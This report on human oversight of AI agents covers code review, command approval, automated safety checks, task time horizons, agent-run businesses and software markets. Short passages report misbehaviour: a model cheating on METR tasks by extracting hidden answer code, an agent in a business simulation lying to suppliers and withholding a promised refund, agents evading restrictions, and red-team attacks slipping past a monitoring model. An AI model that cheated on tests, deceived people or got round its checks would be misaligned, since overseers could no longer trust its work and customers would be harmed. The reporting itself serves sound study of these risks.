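avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passed on Gwern's more general prediction that no combination of person and machine will stay useful for more than ten years. A commenter objected that chess, where both players see the whole board and have limited options, says little about other work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had generalised from chess first, when it seemed to favour human–machine teams. That is a fair complaint about Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't answer the objection. A chess player knows nothing about the position that the engine doesn't. A manager who approves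 a payment may know that the supplier telephoned that morning to dispute the bill, and an agent without that information can't make up for it by calculating faster.

### Review in software development

Software companies offer the best current evidence on what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can inspect before anyone merges it into the shared code. The colleague is approving a finished piece of work, so each approval takes longer than approving a single command but happens less often.

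He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

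The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment still rose by about two-thirds. But the amount of code grew much faster, and the company let automated review cover the difference.

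To estimate how much of the extra output came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI tools. They then subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone, such as the new target. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14 to 18 per cent, and the higher figure could be due to chance.

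This design measures the effect of AI on output but not the effect of review, because the review figures come from one company over time, with no similar company that kept full human review for comparison. Output may have doubled partly because fewer changes had to wait for a person. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer. This could be because there were too few reviewers, but the labelled changes may also have been more difficult.

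Losing the reviews did no obvious harm. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of merged changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the reviews may therefore not have been worth the time they took. But these measures would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to change in two years.

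In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether more code leads to more finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent.

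They explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Its main parameter, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means not easily. If AI multiplies one stage's output by A and human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output rises by a factor of:

[θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

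Here θ measures how strongly the later stage depends on the earlier one. With an illustrative θ of 0.5, the 180 per cent increase in commits at the earlier stage raises the later stage's output by 24 per cent. Even unlimited growth at the earlier stage would raise it by only 26 per cent. As in Amdahl's law, the human part limits the total gain, and in this example AI has almost reached that limit.

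The data show the gains shrinking, but the explanation for this comes from the model. Review is one of several steps between writing code and releasing it. Somebody also has to decide what is worth releasing, test it and coordinate with others. Developers may also put more into each release instead of releasing more often. The developers also chose when to adopt AI. Demirer and colleagues found no difference in trend between the matched groups before adoption, but a developer may start using an agent at the same time as a busy project.

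Customer demand may be another limit. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. If few people want the extra apps, faster review won't make them more valuable.

A company could measure the effect of review directly by requiring human approval for only a random sample of AI-written changes, then comparing their delays and later faults with those of the rest. Neither study included such an experiment.

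### How often people approve without looking

Public records suggest that much AI-written code gets no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Actual oversight is probably higher, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

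*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. The rate for people who run fleets of agents fell below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, so their use of agents explains at most part of the difference from other contributors.

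Users who approve commands one at a time may not be paying much attention either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command. That could be sensible if nearly all the commands are harmless. But 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

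Users approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, from February 2026, found that new users used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

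Users treat plans very differently from commands, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans an agent presents before starting work. A plan comes up once per job and concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than the agent does, whereas she may have to review eighty commands in an afternoon.

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

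Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic alternative. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary developer. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

The decline in the catch rate over a session raises the break-even point for approval. Suppose a developer on $60 an hour spends five seconds on each request, which costs about 8 cents, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. With a catch rate of 17 per cent, approval pays if a dangerous command would cost more than about $4,900. With a catch rate of 5 per cent, the figure is about $16,700. Each unnecessary request takes up the developer's time and also makes them less likely to notice a dangerous command later.

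### Approving only some actions

A company can require human approval for only some of an agent's actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. For 950 of the actions, undoing an error costs $100. The other 50 are irreversible, and an error in one of them costs $20,000. A human review costs $15 per action and catches 60 per cent of errors, while a check by another model costs 10 cents and catches 80 per cent.

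| What the company checks | Cost of checking | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $10,950 | $10,950 |
| Everything, by a person | $15,000 | $4,380 | $19,380 |
| 50 actions at random, by a person | $750 | $10,622 | $11,372 |
| The 50 irreversible actions, by a person | $750 | $4,950 | $5,700 |
| Everything, by another model | $100 | $2,190 | $2,290 |

Random sampling is a poor way to prevent losses because the reviewer spends most of their time on actions that hardly matter. Checking a twentieth of the actions costs a twentieth as much as checking them all and prevents a twentieth of the loss, so the break-even threshold for each action stays the same. Sampling does let a company estimate how often the agent errs, notice when the rate rises, and correct recurring faults.

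*AutoAnalysis* relied on spot checks because AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different developer checked another 30. The second model found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if it missed nothing, the true share of papers with such an error could be as high as 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Bringing that limit below 1 per cent would have required checking about 300 papers and finding no errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that models from different developers may make similar mistakes.

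Asking a person only about irreversible actions saves much more, but a person or a program has to recognise which actions are irreversible. In one case inside Anthropic, the company's agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Nobody can recall a document once strangers have copied it, although uploading a file looks easy to undo. An automated check blocked the upload and asked the user what to do.

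Anthropic's auto mode became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In this mode, a separate model checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking for human approval.

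The checking model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. It caught 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it allowed. A high catch rate isn't enough by itself, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but make the agent useless. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing less risky work.

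A person should review what the model lets through only if she would catch enough of the errors it missed to justify her cost. In the experiment, the model missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5 per cent. In the example above, errors in the 50 irreversible actions still have an expected cost of $2,000 after the model's check. A reviewer who costs $750 would save $1,200 if she caught 60 per cent of the remaining errors, but only about $100 if she caught 5 per cent.

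An agent that tries to get past the check is harder to catch than one that makes ordinary mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks written to find its weaknesses. The check missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Those rates don't apply to everyday use, but some of OpenAI's agents did get around their restrictions in 2026, and an agent that can try repeatedly needs to find only one gap.

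Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This makes sense if such changes are rare and the reviewer has time to study them. Someone who sees two a day can spend half an hour on each, ask the agent for evidence and test the change on a copy of the system. At $60 an hour, each review costs $30. If one change in 100 contains a serious error and the reviewer catches half of these errors, it takes an average of 200 reviews, or $6,000, to catch one. Review therefore saves money if a serious error would cost more than that.

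## How well machines fill the top-level role today

Running a project is a much bigger job than approving a single change to it. The top-level role requires finishing long tasks, directing specialists, and deciding what is worth doing. A high score on one of these abilities is weak evidence about the others. An agent might rewrite a large program without a mistake but be unable to judge whether anyone needs it, and a good manager may not know how to program.

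### Long tasks

The best-known measure of work on long tasks is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. "Length" here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model may finish much sooner. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation:

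1. Skilled people do the software tasks, and METR records their times.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

If t is the human time, h the 50 per cent horizon and k the steepness of the curve, then:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

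Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for all but the last model below.

| Model | Release or measurement | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

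When METR published its paper, time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 they doubled every three months or slightly more, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left METR with few failures to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, and METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

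A company would be unlikely to put an agent that fails half the time in charge of a project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon at about 4 hours. Combined with its 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, this implies that k = 1, so the model would complete about 94 per cent of one-hour tasks and 67 per cent of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less.

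Cheating also affects the measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. For the top-level role, they should count against a model more than ordinary failures do, because a manager who tampers with records to hit targets is worse than one who misses the targets.

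In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the most capable models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal index of ability, so the estimate assumes that the older relationship between the index and the time horizon still holds.

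Even a perfect measurement of this kind would leave out most of a manager's work, because METR's original test excluded coordination and the choice of aims by design. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how the original tasks differ from real ones. A computer scores every task, which limits the need for value judgements. No task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise a single mistake.

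### The same measure inside the laboratories

Companies can also record how often agents succeed at the work their staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes, if typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours. These horizons are about 7 and 15 times shorter, respectively, than METR's figures for Mythos Preview. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, but the larger gap at 80 per cent makes sense. In real work, an agent can fail at a short task because the request was vague or a program it needed was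 broken, so agents complete short tasks less reliably than METR's tests suggest.

Naam finds a larger gap. He calculates an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty software, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's tests to current models gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while somebody who knows the code well may be up to 10 times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to about 3 and 4 times, so the tests still seem to overstate what agents can do at work, but by much less.

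The kind of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If staff gave the agents harder work in October than in March, the true improvement was larger than the figures show.

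### Directing software: Biomni

Biomni, the Stanford system that Drexler cites, tests whether a general model can direct specialised tools. To build it, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first had a language model read 2,500 recent papers, 100 from each of 25 fields of biology, and list the tools, software and databases that the research had required. Human experts checked the tools before adding them. The collection has 314 tools, software packages and databases.

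Given a request, Biomni selects the resources that seem relevant, writes a plan, and carries it out by writing and running code, revising the plan as results come in. On eight kinds of research task, such as diagnosing a rare disease or finding the gene behind a trait, it took between 6 and 24 steps on average, but used no more than four of the specialised tools on any kind of task.

Huang and colleagues compared it with people and with simpler systems on multiple-choice questions.

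| Test | Biomni | Human experts | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that require searching databases | 74.4% | 74.7% | 40.8% (coding agent) |
| Questions about DNA and protein sequences | 81.9% | 78.8% | |
| 52 biomedical questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard general test | 17.3% | | 12.8% (coding agent), 6.0% (language model alone) |

On the eight research tasks, Biomni did 43 per cent better on average than the coding agent. It also did 20 per cent better than a version of itself that called tools one at a time instead of writing code to combine them. This second comparison is the best evidence about coordination, because the two versions differ in how the model directs its resources. The much larger gain over the language model alone, about 400 per cent, mostly shows how little the model could do without tools.

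Huang and colleagues left specialised methods out of the multiple-choice comparison because they wanted to measure general ability. The scores therefore don't show whether a general model with 314 resources beats a system built for one of these tests. On the research tasks, the model they tested without tools was Claude Sonnet 3.7, and much stronger models have appeared since.

In a case study, a researcher gave Biomni 458 files of glucose and body temperature readings from 30 people and asked whether they contained biologically meaningful patterns of heat production. Biomni inferred mealtimes from rises in glucose, then compared people's temperatures before and after meals. The 10-step analysis took about 40 minutes, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Epocrates also reports that Biomni's developers call their work on protein design and laboratory automation preliminary.

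The researcher kept the top role in this example. They supplied the data, asked the question and had to decide whether the answer was interesting. Stanford HAI's *Stanford scientists build an AI lab partner* describes the usual arrangement, in which a scientist can review the plan and monitor each step. The developers say the resulting traceable record makes the science more rigorous and easier to reproduce (Stanford University, 2026). It also lets the scientist exercise real control, provided they have time to read it.

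### One agent or several

Biomni directs software, which does much the same thing each time somebody runs it. Other agents are harder to direct because they can misunderstand a request or repeat work that another agent has done. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several:

- Independent agents work separately, and the software combines their answers.
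- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and collects the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents talk directly to one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents talk.

The researchers tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every design the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so a team couldn't score higher just by doing more calculation. Better models improved the average results of all five designs, but no design was best for every task.

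In the December 2025 version, a centralised team did about 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent can examine a company's revenue while another examines its costs, without either waiting for the other. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Splitting such a task saves no time, and the agents use part of their budget telling one another what they have done.

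This partly supports Ngo's doubt about dividing complex jobs among services. The bicycle company could safely ask one agent to compare battery suppliers and another to survey customers. But if it gave the battery and the frame to separate agents, each new battery would require changes to the frame, and the agents would need to exchange messages after every change.

Messaging overhead also rises with team size. A team of 8 agents has 28 possible pairs, and a team of 16 has 120. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text agents used when they built web applications together. The amount per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of it.

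Eight agents may not have been the cheapest team, even if each used fewer tokens than an agent working alone. Suppose one agent uses 10 million tokens to build an application, while eight agents use 4 million each, or 32 million in total. A company would pay for the extra tokens only if it needed the application sooner or if the larger team built a better one.

### People who direct many agents

Researchers at OpenAI now direct small teams of agents themselves. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10 per cent ran at least 16. Each day, the agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher, up from 0.5. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

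Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, went further in July 2026, with one engineer supervising about 50 agent workflows. A port suits this arrangement unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one must do. Agents can run both versions and compare the results, so they need to ask the engineer fewer questions. He would probably have had much more to decide if the agents had been designing a new product.

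Barak and Edelman's human-led firm would similarly have a person in charge and agents as the engineers. These cases show that the arrangement is practical for software. But nobody ran the same port with an AI orchestrator in the engineer's place, so we can't tell whether the person directs agents better than a machine would.

### Running a small business

Whoever runs a business has to keep making decisions after any single task is finished, and early mistakes reduce the money available later. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench to simulate this. An agent receives $500 and a vending machine, finds suppliers by email, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee.

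In the first version, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But in its worst run, the model ended with less money than it started with. All the models Andon Labs tested had runs that went badly wrong, often after the agent misread a delivery date and never recovered. An owner with only one business could therefore do much worse than the average.

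A harder version, released in November 2025, simulates a full year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, which newer models may well have exceeded. That was a profit, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance, and it lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid.

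Anthropic's Project Vend tried the same thing with real goods. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. When somebody offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

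In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and better software largely ended the losses. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. This agent reduced the number of discounts but approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic concluded that it had not helped much. Fixed procedures, such as making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more.

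The result casts doubt on the idea that a company can improve a weak agent by putting another one above it. Both agents ran on Claude models and tended to give customers what they asked for, so the chief executive shared a fault it was supposed to correct. One based on a different model might have done better. In any case, Anthropic had chosen the business and its aim, and the agents only had to pursue that aim.

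### Choosing what to work on

Deciding what is worth doing is harder to test, since nobody can score a research direction on the day it is chosen. This also makes the ability harder to train, because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can check a program or a proof far more easily than whether an idea will matter in two years.

METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, but a borderline design may still be of no use to the people who asked for it.

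In another experiment, METR set the goal and let the agents choose which ideas to try. The goal came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had spent about $2,500 worth of work on each 1 per cent gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. Six AI models then started from an already fast version, with up to $10,000 each to spend.

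GPT-5.5 made it about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while two older models made no real progress. A gain of 1.5 per cent costs about $3,750 when people do the work. METR estimated that agents gave better value than people only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, but it considers the human cost very uncertain. The contest's organiser thought about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many weren't very original. Newer models could do better.

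*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) came closer to testing the whole job by giving agents open research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can build and run experiments and still not produce research that experts accept.

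### What the laboratories report

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities. At that time, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Counting these as machine successes would overstate what the agents can do alone, because people did part of the work. The November figure of 35 per cent covers only unaided success.

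For November, OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. Those who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them, although models had helped to carry them out. Some who worked on pretraining had developed solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff generally thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one was not at all sure this advantage would last. They have an interest in believing they are better, but they also see the agents' proposals every day.

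Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. Leading work is also different from choosing it. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run is unstable, and Claude plans and runs every experiment, Claude has led the investigation but the researcher decided what to investigate.

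In September, METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, partly by testing it on five difficult tasks. For a separate investigation, published in November, METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

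If so, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times its earlier level, and AI raised that to 2 times. The estimate depends heavily on trust in METR, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. It also depends on models that the public can't test. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, but METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause.

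Even a true doubling of the pace of research would be little evidence of who chooses its aims. By Amdahl's law, agents could double the pace while people still set every direction, if choosing and judging had taken people no more than half of the original time. If agents kept getting faster, those decisions would take up a growing share of each project's time, and a laboratory would have more to gain from handing them to agents too.

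## Who earns the revenue: makers of general agents or of specialised software

A specialised product can be better than a general agent and still lose its customers. Suppose a lawyer values legal research at $500 a month when she does it with a general agent and $600 with a specialised product that costs $200 a month. If she had neither, the specialised product would be worth buying. But if her office already pays for the general agent because she uses it to write letters, the specialised product adds only $100 of value, and she won't pay $200 for it.

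A worse product can keep its customers if switching is expensive. An office that has stored ten years of research in a specialised product, for example, could spend more on moving that research and retraining staff than a better agent would save. Test scores are therefore a poor guide to market share.

### Replacement, component or finished service

A general agent can replace a specialised product or call it as a component. The specialised firm can also pay to use a general model and sell a finished service. Suppose an office of 20 lawyers pays a research firm $200 a month per lawyer, or $4,000 a month.

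If a general agent replaces the product, the office cancels its subscription and the research firm earns nothing. If the agent calls the product as a component, the lawyers ask the agent their questions, and it searches the firm's database for 10 cents a search. At 10,000 searches a month, the firm earns $1,000. If the firm instead connects a general model to its database and sells the result under its own name, it might still charge $4,000 and pay the model's developer $600.

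| | Agent replaces the product | Agent calls the product | Firm sells a finished service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research firm receives | Nothing | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Research firm pays for a model | Nothing | Nothing | $600 |
| Left for its other costs and profit | Nothing | $1,000 | $3,400 |
| Lawyers deal with | The agent's maker | The agent's maker | The research firm |
| Stronger bargaining position | The agent's maker | The agent's maker, unless the database is unique | The research firm, if it can change models |

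The company that sells directly to the lawyers can usually change suppliers without the lawyers noticing. The agent's maker could send the searches to a rival database that charges 8 cents, and the research firm would have to match that price or lose the business. A research firm that sells lawyers a finished service can likewise switch to a cheaper model unless its current developer matches the price.

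Legal software companies are already trying more than one of these arrangements. The Law Gazette reported that on 24 February 2026 Anthropic said its workplace agent, Claude Cowork, would connect directly to products such as DocuSign and LegalZoom. These products would then be components of the agent. Anthropic also showed how Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had used Anthropic's software kit to rebuild its own legal agent, CoCounsel. The same day, LexisNexis, a competitor of Westlaw, added Anthropic's legal plug-in to its own platform. Anthropic therefore supplies legal software companies that it might also replace.

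This makes revenue figures easy to misread. In the finished-service example, the research firm reports $4,000 of revenue and the model developer reports $600, although the lawyers paid only $4,000. A model developer's revenue can grow because specialised firms are doing well and buying more from it. Comparing the two kinds of company requires subtracting what each pays the other from its own revenue.

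### What protects a specialised firm

Cheap general models could make some specialised assets more valuable. In *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) compare language models to steam power, which made mechanical work cheaper. When an input gets cheaper, its substitutes lose value and its complements, the things people use alongside it, gain value. They count routine writing among the substitutes for language models, and good data, specialised tools and human oversight among the complements. The argument is sound, but a specialised firm benefits only if it owns the complement and customers can't easily get it elsewhere.

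A private database comes closest to meeting that condition. Morningstar judged in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* that Anthropic's legal plug-in threatened Thomson Reuters's software for automating legal work more than its database. A general agent can follow written instructions for reviewing a contract, but it can't reconstruct an archive it has never seen. Many court judgments are public, so the protection comes mainly from what Thomson Reuters has added to them, such as editors' summaries and classifications. Even a unique database might earn its owner less when supplied to a general agent than when sold as part of a finished service, because the agent's maker would deal with the customers.

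Integration with a customer's systems is another advantage. Hasan and colleagues describe Debrief, a tool at the bank Morgan Stanley. About 40 seconds after a client meeting, it gives the adviser a summary, a draft email and updated client records, work that used to take 30 minutes. Almost any general model could write the summary. Updating the records correctly also requires secure connections to the bank's data and controls that satisfy its regulators. But a bank that builds those connections itself can change its software supplier fairly easily, so the connections protect a specialised firm only if the firm controls them.

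In some fields the law delays new products. A program that diagnoses disease generally needs a regulator's approval before hospitals can use it, and releasing a better general model isn't enough to get that approval. Legal research software needs no such approval, so liability and trust matter more there. According to the technology news site DIGIT, Anthropic said that its plug-in does not give legal advice and that licensed attorneys should review its analysis before relying on it, so a lawyer who cites an invented case is still responsible.

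A specialised firm could offer to share that risk, but it would have to charge for it. If one research report in 2,000 led to a $50,000 claim, covering claims would cost an average of $25 a report. A lawyer might pay that when preparing for a large trial, but probably not for a routine question about a parking fine. A firm that takes on no more liability than Anthropic does has to rely on its reputation.

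### What weakens it

Agents that can operate any program make integration between programs less valuable. An office might once have bought its research, billing and document software from one company because the programs worked together. An agent that can log in to each program and copy results between them makes it easier to buy them separately. It could also move years of stored research to a competitor's product, making it much easier to switch.

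Companies that charge per user can lose revenue if agents let fewer people do the same work. If the office in the example needs only 12 lawyers instead of 20, its bill falls from $4,000 to $2,400 a month, even if it does as much research as before. The research firm could instead charge $4 per completed job. It would then earn the original $4,000 from 1,000 jobs, however many lawyers the office employs.

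A firm that buys a general model takes a further risk if it charges a flat price per user. Suppose it pays the model's developer $1 for each job. At 1,000 jobs a month, the firm keeps $3,000 of the $4,000 the office pays. If the lawyers' agents start sending 4,000 jobs a month, the whole $4,000 goes to the developer.

Customers can also use coding agents to write their own software. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June 2026, in which 32 per cent said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with these agents. The share was highest in technology (41 per cent) and among healthcare providers and insurers (39 per cent).

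This is a loss for software sellers, but the figure doesn't measure its size. A hospital that builds its own page for booking meeting rooms counts the same as one that replaces its patient records system, and hospitals are far more likely to build the booking page. An organisation must also maintain the software it builds. When a court changes its filing rules, a company that sells filing software can make one update for all its customers, while an office with its own program has to notice the change and update the program itself.

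### The share-price fall of February 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that let Claude Cowork automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, shares in companies that sell software and professional information fell steeply as investors reacted to the prospect of general agents entering these markets. The table gives some of the losses reported in Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

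| Company | Business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal, tax and news information | Nearly 18% |
| RELX | Legal and scientific information | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and medical information | About 13% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Morningstar | Investment research | 9% |

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 0.84 per cent that day. *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* reports that S&P's index of software and services companies fell 4 per cent, losing more than $285 billion of market value. It also reports that shares in security software companies fell later in the month, after Anthropic released a program that finds and repairs security weaknesses.

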